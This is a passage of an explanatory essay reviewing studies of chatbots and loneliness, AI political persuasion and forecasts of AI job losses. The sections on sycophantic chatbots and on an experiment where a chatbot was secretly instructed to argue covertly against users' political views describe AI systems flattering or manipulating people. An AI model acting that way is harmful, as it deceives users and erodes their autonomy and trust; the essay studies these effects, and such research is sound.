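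Dropout also differed between the groups: by the final survey, 14% of the fourteen-day group and 26% of the control group had left. If contented people in the control group were more likely to leave, abstaining would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had recorded. Finally, they planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and found one of 0.1. When a trial has too few participants to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates of that effect tend to be too large.

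Even if the estimate is right, starting to use ChatGPT may not make people lonelier by the same amount. Lending a car to someone who has always walked to work would show the effects of the first weeks of driving, but taking a car from a commuter for two weeks would show how an established driver copes without one. She may get lifts from a colleague and enjoy the company, but she still lives twenty miles from her office and her neighbours still drive, so the effects of losing the car are not simply the reverse of the effects of starting to drive.

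AI assistants raise the same difficulty. Regular users have built routines around them, and two weeks may be too short to rebuild their earlier habits. The novelty of abstaining may also affect the results. Users' friends and colleagues still use AI, so removing it from one person does not recreate a world without it.

The effect of removing a product is still worth knowing when hundreds of millions of people already use it, and Zhao and colleagues point out that non-users will become harder to recruit. Withdrawal trials can also include people with years of exposure. In this trial, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the number of minutes they used it each day made no difference. A slowly accumulating effect would produce this pattern, but the trial did not assign people's starting dates, and those who signed up early may also differ from those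 who came later.

### Why the trials disagree

Other trials have found harm, benefit or neither, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers gave a randomly chosen group Flourish, an AI app designed to improve mental health. After six weeks, this group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than the control group, and its resilience had increased while the control group's had not. This is good evidence that a chatbot designed to improve mental health can help, but it is little evidence about the effects of a general assistant that people happen to confide in.

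A chatbot's effect on loneliness depends as much on what the person would otherwise be doing as on the chatbot's design. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, people who texted a chatbot every day became less lonely, but they improved less than people who texted a randomly assigned human. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them. The same chatbot could therefore make someone less lonely if it replaces watching videos alone, but lonelier if it replaces calling a friend.

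In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. However, a trial with roughly 90 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. A simple comparison would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect the effect of 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found. The null result therefore rules out a large average effect over three weeks, but it doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' result.

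A much larger trial found a null result that is harder to dismiss. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it friendlier or colder in five graded steps. The friendlier versions claimed feelings and showed interest in building a relationship. Compared with the colder versions, they had no detectable effect on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations), so a month of friendliness made very little difference on average. Because everyone in the trial talked to an AI, this comparison doesn't show whether using a chatbot at all affects emotional health.

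Users of the friendlier versions were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, although these versions lost much of their initial appeal over the month. Kirk and colleagues looked for people whose sadness at parting grew while their enjoyment fell, which they regard as a possible early sign of dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a friendlier model instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and is not a clinical diagnosis.

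The effect of conversation topic was also ambiguous. People who discussed emotional subjects for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated British politics. But Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had used the chatbot only once, and found that the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. Talking about feelings may have displaced something more beneficial without doing direct harm. This interpretation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session or month-long study.

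Trials also differ in which harms they measure. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one, but they spent just as much time with other people. Measuring only hours of socialising would therefore have missed the harm, and measuring only how people felt after each chat would have made sycophancy look beneficial. In a separate test, 55% of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one and one that challenged them, mostly because they felt it understood them.

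Surveys without random assignment are harder still to interpret. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall, but those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with people. Surveying people twice helps to establish whether the companionship or the lower well-being came first, but it cannot rule out that users were already withdrawing from their friends when they turned to a chatbot.

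### One or two people in 981

All these trials measure averages, and an average can stay the same while a few people come to serious harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. A group of 981 typical users would include about 1.5 such people on average, and there is a 23% chance that it would include none.

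ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). If the share was still 0.15%, that was about 1.35 million people a week. CTV News reported in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI had passed a billion active users across all its products.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can alter such figures considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 is over-attached, and that a detector finds 90% of these people but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly. More than half of those flagged would be false alarms, even though the detector classified 99.9% of the other users correctly. Some people with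 heightened attachment may also be unharmed by it.

A trial that finds no cases of a problem can still put an upper limit on how common it is. As with side effects in drug trials, a problem that affects a proportion 3/*n* of users has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once among *n* people. If no cases appear, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Doctors call this the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 note in the *BMJ*, urged surgeons to remember it when an operation had so far gone without complications.

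*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* illustrates the rule with a hospital that starts placing low-risk heart patients in beds without monitors. If the first 100 patients come to no harm, the risk is probably low, but it could still be as high as 3%.

With no cases among 981 people, the upper limit on the rate is 3/981, or 0.31%. A rate that high would be twice OpenAI's estimate and would mean about 2.75 million affected people a week among 900 million users. The table shows the upper limits for other trial sizes, calculated the same way.

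| People in the trial | Expected cases if the true rate is 0.15% | Chance of seeing none | Upper limit if none are seen | The same limit among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 0.2 | 84% | 2.5% | 23 million |
| 981 | 1.5 | 23% | 0.31% | 2.8 million |
| 2,028 | 3 | 5% | 0.15% | 1.3 million |
| 10,000 | 15 | Almost zero | 0.03% | 270,000 |

Even these limits are too optimistic. They hold only if the people in the trial resemble ordinary users and use the chatbot as much, and if the researchers would recognise a case of harm. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and people pressed it only for technical problems. With about 2,000 participants, the absence of harm reports is compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.15%. But someone who is gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot may not think to report it.

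### Expanding a trial in stages

A small pilot is useful for catching common problems. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot for five days. The team first ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, mainly to test the software. While reading the conversations, they noticed that the model sometimes made the exchanges more emotional, so they changed its instructions and checked the change internally before starting the main trial. A pilot of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a problem that affects one user in 40, but it will probably miss one that affects one in 1,000.

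To detect rare harms, later stages need comparison groups and many more people. Detecting whether a new version doubles the rate from 0.15% to 0.30% would take about 16,000 people in each of two groups, which together is more than thirty times the number who completed the OpenAI and MIT trial. Only a company with a very large user base could easily do this, for instance by releasing an update to a random half of its users first. But Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and agree to take part. That seems right, but the people who agree may be less vulnerable than those who refuse or never read the invitation.

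Researchers would need fewer participants if they recruited people most at risk, such as very lonely people or heavy users of companion chatbots. If 3% of such a group would become over-attached with the old version and 6% with the new one, about 760 people per group would be enough. But the trial would expose vulnerable people to a product that might hurt them. A better design would recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily and randomly offer some of them a safer version or a supported break. This would expose nobody to more risk than they had already chosen. However, a break could distress someone who relies on the chatbot, so researchers would need to be able to restore access quickly.

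Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes two ways to study dangerous relationships with chatbots without creating them. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is reading court records from cases of alleged harm and exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Court records can show how a relationship deteriorated, but not how common such cases are, because they include only cases that reached a court. Simulated users could reveal how a model replies to someone who is becoming attached to it, but researchers would need human data to check whether a real person would become attached in the same way.

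OpenAI's own tests also assess the model's replies. Since October 2025, the company's standard safety tests for new models have covered emotional reliance, which they did not when it released the sycophantic update. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, OpenAI scored a new version of GPT-5 as following its guidelines 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. A developer can run such a test before every release, but it would have to follow users to find out whether they become less dependent.

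It would also have to follow them for longer. None of these trials had people use or avoid a chatbot for more than six weeks, while the harms that worry researchers may take a year or more to appear. Even in these short trials, some effects appeared late. Zhao and colleagues found no difference in people's sense of competence and autonomy at the end of the fourteen days, but they found a clear difference two weeks later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose mainly in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. A company could keep contacting the people in each stage for a year or two after it moved on to the next, even if it had replaced the model by then. The results would come too late for the version those people first used, but they would show whether the short trials had measured the right things.

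## Forecasts and experiments on political persuasion

Researchers have had few dated predictions to test about chatbots and loneliness, but more about political persuasion. Several well-known people publicly predicted that AI-made falsehoods would disrupt the 2024 elections. That year, 3.7 billion people in 72 countries could vote (Sanders, 2024). Since then, researchers have also run large experiments on how far AI can change political opinions.

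### Predictions for 2024

In June 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI-made content (Fox Business, *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI*). He also warned in Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023) that "you can't trust anything that you see or hear". *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, a newsletter from the same spring, quotes the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin as claiming that "2024 will be the last human election", after which the side with more computing power would win.

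Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press in December 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" (Fortune, 2023). He added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong.

A few weeks later, a report ranked false information as the most severe risk of the next two years. False information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies", according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024). The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts' perceptions, as IISD explains, not from a model of how falsehoods change votes. Carolina Klint of Marsh McLennan, a consultancy that co-produced the report, told CNBC Africa that AI offered new ways of "influencing large populations of voters".

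Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more careful. It wrote that language models would "almost certainly" be used to fabricate content before the next general election, due by January 2025, and that deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people) were likely to become more advanced.

### Counting the fakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, had predicted no such wave. They argued that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but not to distribute. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide.

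In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate, for instance, had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. They estimated that a forger without AI could have made something similar to each of the other 39 for at most a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or actors, were seven times as common as AI-made content in its collection of falsehoods about the US election. In one cheap fake from India, someone cut the word "not" out of an opposition leader's prediction that the prime minister would not win.

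VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the European elections, and that they mostly reached people who already agreed with them. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake recording of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Its maker spent 20 minutes and $1 on it, but PolitiFact noted in its review of the year that nobody repeated it. The consultant who ordered the recording faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

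These counts include only fakes that someone identified as AI-made. A false message written by a chatbot and forwarded in a private WhatsApp group would probably never reach a database. Items can also be misidentified, and the *WIRED* database wrongly included a video made with a hired actor. The counts also don't show how many people saw each item or whether anyone voted differently because of it. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it covers a longer period.

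Forecasts and experiments on political persuasion miss a harm that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, politicians can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and this leaves no AI-made item to count. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) recounts how Donald Trump falsely claimed in August 2024 that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at her rally.

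### No record of what came before

To show that AI made public information worse, a researcher needs a baseline measurement of how much false material circulated before the new tools arrived. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* that most earlier work on disinformation consists of separate case studies that nobody has made comparable.

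In a hypothetical case, fact-checkers log 60 AI-made fakes and 400 others in 2024. If the same method would have found 400 fakes in 2020, AI may have added 60, but if it would have found 460, forgers may simply have changed their tools. Without the 2020 count, the 60 AI-made fakes are consistent with both explanations.

Even with both counts, AI might not fully explain a difference between them. Between the two US elections, Elon Musk bought Twitter and made deep cuts to the teams that fought misinformation there, which could have increased false posts of every kind. Lai and colleagues think fraud is easier to study, because people tracked online scams and the resulting losses before generative AI. Trust in democracy is much harder to study, because researchers would need records of people's attitudes and of the sources that shaped them. Of 86 articles and reports on generative AI's harms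 to the information environment, Lai and colleagues found only nine that claimed to measure an effect, all in one-off laboratory experiments.

### Which forecasts failed

If Etzioni meant a flood of AI-made falsehoods, his forecast was wrong, unless the counts missed most of them. The forecast deserves some credit for being testable, because he named an election and described something people could look for. Warnings like his may have led officials and companies to prepare, but that would not explain why so many forgers kept using simple editing instead of AI.

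Schmidt's forecast was too vague to be proved wrong, because someone could call almost any election a mess. Harris and Raskin gave a year but didn't explain how to tell whether an election was "human". The World Economic Forum said only what "may" happen, so no outcome could contradict its forecast. Events in Romania came close to what that forecast described. In December 2024 the country's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a manipulation campaign on TikTok. But those reports mainly described coordinated accounts and paid influencers, and the forecast was about "several" countries.

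The NCSC correctly predicted that people would use AI to fabricate content, but this was nearly certain in advance, and the prediction did not cover whether the content would affect voters. Klint's statement specified no date, so no election could prove it wrong. Researchers can test it by experiment, though, because it was a claim about what AI can do.

### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

In experiments on political persuasion, people usually state their opinion, talk to a chatbot that tries to change it, and then state their opinion again. In US trials described by PsyPost, a chat of about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than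 standard campaign advertisements.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader, without saying which, for a typed conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

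The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals and did about eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

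| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

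Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to +1.6). The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing the false ones.

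Another experiment measured behaviour by having people decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the revised version says more than three times. This ratio compares the increases in donations, not total donations. It is less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1), because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

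In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered about policy, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

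### Eight weeks of hints

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss an assigned topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT and paid American voters to use it for four weeks so that it became familiar. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

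In the covert group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

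| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question index, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| People in the comparison | 2,566 | 1,406 |
| Time from persuasion to measurement | Up to eight weeks | Minutes |

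The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the index and is not distinguishable from zero on the single question about $1,500. The confidence interval for that question also includes a shift of almost 4 points, which would be large in an election.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, though, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and a list of suggested conversation topics, which raised the figure to 60%. Overall, basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

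### From the laboratory to daily life

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The results from Velez and colleagues can be used to estimate how much each step reduced the effect. Being in the covert group raised people's chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those people had shifted as much as people in the open conversation (0.36 standard deviations), the covert group's average shift would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 standard deviations. It was 0.034, so the effect among people who received the message was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation.

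Part of this loss came from participants paying less attention to the argument. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income interrupted a discussion of something else and totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repetition did not make up for this. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

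Decay also widens the gap, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect within minutes. They planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it when the covert effect proved small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. If the effect faded as fast as the AI's effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after ten months, which is close to the covert result. Velez and colleagues also ran a side experiment in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and 60% of the effect remained after three weeks.

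Outside experiments, people can avoid discussing politics with an AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most studies of AI persuasion give participants no choice about exposure. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting featured in about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026. People who raise politics tend to have the firmest views. The participants in Velez and colleagues' own study were also unusual, since only 4,423 of the 4.97 million voters they invited enrolled.

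Finally, in a campaign, opponents respond to each other's arguments, and people also hear from journalists and friends before they vote. Participants in the experiments heard one side without interruption, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast replies may have left them little chance to think of objections.

A rough calculation combines these losses. Suppose that 10 million people vote in a referendum and that a campaign gets 500,000 of its opponents into an openly persuasive conversation. If 21% of them switch sides, the campaign gains 105,000 supporters. If 15% of that effect lasts until polling day, 15,750 people vote differently. Each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin moves by 31,500 votes, or about 0.3 percentage points.

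| Opponents reached | Share of the effect that lasts | Votes switched | Change in the margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100% (conversation just before voting) | 105,000 | 2.1 |
| 500,000 | 60% (about three weeks) | 63,000 | 1.3 |
| 500,000 | 15% (about ten months) | 15,750 | 0.3 |
| 50,000 | 15% (about ten months) | 1,575 | 0.03 |

The numbers of voters reached are invented, and the calculation assumes that these voters would react like paid volunteers discussing an unfamiliar policy. The effect would probably be smaller on a familiar issue. A rival campaign doing the same would cancel much of the effect.

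Covert persuasion has a smaller effect per person but could reach far more people. If 2.5 million opponents in the same referendum used a chatbot whose owner had secretly instructed it to persuade them, a shift of 1 percentage point would switch 25,000 votes, more than the open campaign would switch in ten months. But 3,160 participants are too few to establish whether such a small effect exists.

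### Overstated, or still to come

Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction supports the view that people overstated the danger. They predicted that distribution would be the obstacle, and Velez and colleagues ran into that obstacle with a chatbot they controlled completely. Earlier alarms also came to little. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, and a 1912 US bill would have made it a crime to edit photographs of people without their consent. But those alarms were about weaker tools, so they are limited evidence about the danger from stronger ones.

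The harm could instead build up slowly. In the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues, the covert effect showed no clear sign of growing, which is evidence against this. But most of the group had heard nothing about basic income until the last three weeks, so any effect had little time to build up. Other harms, such as the liar's dividend, may already be happening unmeasured.

There are also reasons to expect language models to become more persuasive. Earlier research found them no more persuasive than ordinary campaigning, but the newer models tested by Chen, Kalla and Le were more persuasive than standard advertisements. A company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, or let it press people harder. Regulation may not keep up. The American Prospect (2026) reported in April that most state laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose their use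 of AI.

But a pushier chatbot would be easier to detect. Even with the mild version, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it than people in the control group. Outsiders could also send a chatbot the same questions every month and check whether its answers had begun to favour one side.

The evidence suggests that the danger of deepfakes in 2024 was overstated. The danger from chatbots is less settled, because they are already very persuasive once a conversation starts, and their effect on elections depends largely on how many such conversations people have. Anthropic's figure of 0.5% is a baseline, at least for one company's users, and repeating the count before the next presidential election would show whether the opportunity for persuasion is growing.

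## Forecasting job losses from AI

Governments have counted jobs every month for decades, so forecasters of job losses have a baseline, which researchers studying election falsehoods lacked. But forecasters cannot observe what employment would have been without AI, and it is hard to estimate because employment also changes with interest rates, trade and the after-effects of a pandemic.

In the best-known recent forecast, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". Both forecasts could be right, because McCrory's runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, though Lichtenberg (2026),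 in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, presents them as in sharp tension.

### Adding up tasks

Many forecasts of this kind start from an exposure measure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. The analyst first splits each occupation into tasks, usually with O\*NET, a US government database covering around 800 occupations. People or a language model then rate each task. In a widely used 2023 scheme by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise. The analyst then averages the scores, for instance by weighting each task by the time it takes up. For an invented office assistant, the sum might be:

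| Task | Share of working time | Rating | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and reports | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Updating the company's records | 40% | 0.5 | 20% |
| Meeting visitors | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| Handling post and supplies | 15% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 40% |

The 40% describes tasks and not people. It doesn't mean that 40% of office assistants will lose their jobs, or that any will.

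### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Readers mistook an earlier estimate of how many jobs could be automated for a forecast of job losses. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to estimate the probability for each of 702 occupations, based on nine job requirements such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. "High risk" meant a probability above 70%. They thought these jobs might be automatable within "a decade or two", but said they were not estimating how many would actually disappear.

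US payrolls grew from about 136 million people in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. The number of accountants and auditors also grew, although their estimated probability of automation was 94%. The ranking of occupations by risk proved more accurate than the headline estimate. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD used later risk scores that built on the same approach and found that, across 21 countries, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones between 2012 and 2019.

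The total also depended on rating whole occupations. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk.

Other job forecasts have a similar record. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Massenkoff and McCrory, cites an estimate that about a quarter of US jobs could move abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate. The US government's forecasts for each occupation have usually got the direction right, but they have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends in a straight line.

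### From possible use to actual use

Usage data can narrow an exposure measure from what AI could do to what people ask it to do. Anthropic publishes such data in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised conversations, such as whether the purpose was work, study or personal, and how much autonomy the user gave the model. Massenkoff and McCrory use the index to calculate what they call "observed exposure":

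1. Claude matches conversations to O\*NET tasks.
2. A task counts as covered if a language model could speed it up in theory and enough work-related conversations involve it.
3. Covered tasks get full weight if people hand them over to the model entirely, and half weight if they work through them with it.
4. The average over an occupation's tasks, weighted by working time, is its observed exposure.

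If many people drafted letters together with Claude but nobody used it to update company records, the office assistant's exposure would fall from 40% to 10%. In the real data, computing and mathematical occupations have a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have none. Anthropic has not seen Claude do some feasible tasks, such as authorising drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed.

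This measure reflects one company's customers. It leaves out an insurer that handles claims with a rival's model, or a firm that runs an open model on its own computers, so a low score can mean either that workers don't use AI or that they use another developer's model. Claude is especially popular for writing code, which raises the score for programmers. The index also records the task but not the user's occupation, so a biologist who asks for a short program adds to the exposure of programmers.

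The theoretical ratings are also out of date because they describe the language models of early 2023. Step 2 relies on these ratings, so a task that only newer models can do adds nothing to observed exposure, no matter how often people use Claude for it.

### How 40% exposure can become a 2% loss

To get from exposure to job losses, a forecaster needs a risk model with several further steps. Suppose that 100,000 people work as office assistants and that the 40% is a share of their working hours. The other numbers are invented:

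- Half of them work for employers that have adopted AI by the forecast date, which leaves 20% of all hours.
- AI is worth its cost, including the time spent checking its work, for half of those hours, which leaves 10%.
- It halves the time needed, which saves 5% of all hours.
- Office work becomes cheaper, so firms want 3% more of it.

Employers then need 95,000 × 1.03, or 97,850 assistants, a loss of about 2%. The same exposure can lead to very different results:

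| Scenario | Adoption | Worth the cost | Time saved | Extra demand | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% | −2% |
| Stronger demand | 50% | 50% | 50% | 8% | +3% |
| Fast, thorough adoption | 90% | 90% | 80% | 10% | −19% |

Whether jobs disappear depends on demand. Amodei made this argument in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill people's time and make them far more productive. A month later, he again warned that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

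Multiplying in this way assumes that each hour saved reduces the need for workers by the same amount. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe jobs whose tasks depend on one another. Employment in these jobs might fall only once AI handles all of the tasks, in which case losses would be small for years and then rise suddenly. According to McCrory, there is no occupation in O\*NET for which Claude yet handles every task.

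Adoption can also lag far behind capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Progress since then has made the first date look late. The gap is still informative, although the researchers' answers varied with the wording of the questions.

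An employer can cut its staff by 2% without dismissing anyone, by not replacing some of the people who leave. The effect would then fall on people looking for a first job.

### Young workers on the payroll

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind in payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for more than 26 million US workers. The study covers firms that were in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time. It sorts occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' measure.

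Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses would barely change a national average.

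Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs and were not dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed. The decline was steepest where people use Claude to automate tasks. Employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10% weaker in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, while use that complements workers had no clear effect. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously be worse in the occupations where people use Claude for automation.

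However, the 19% would equal AI's effect only if, without AI, jobs for young programmers would have grown as fast as jobs for young cleaners and care workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown causation.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

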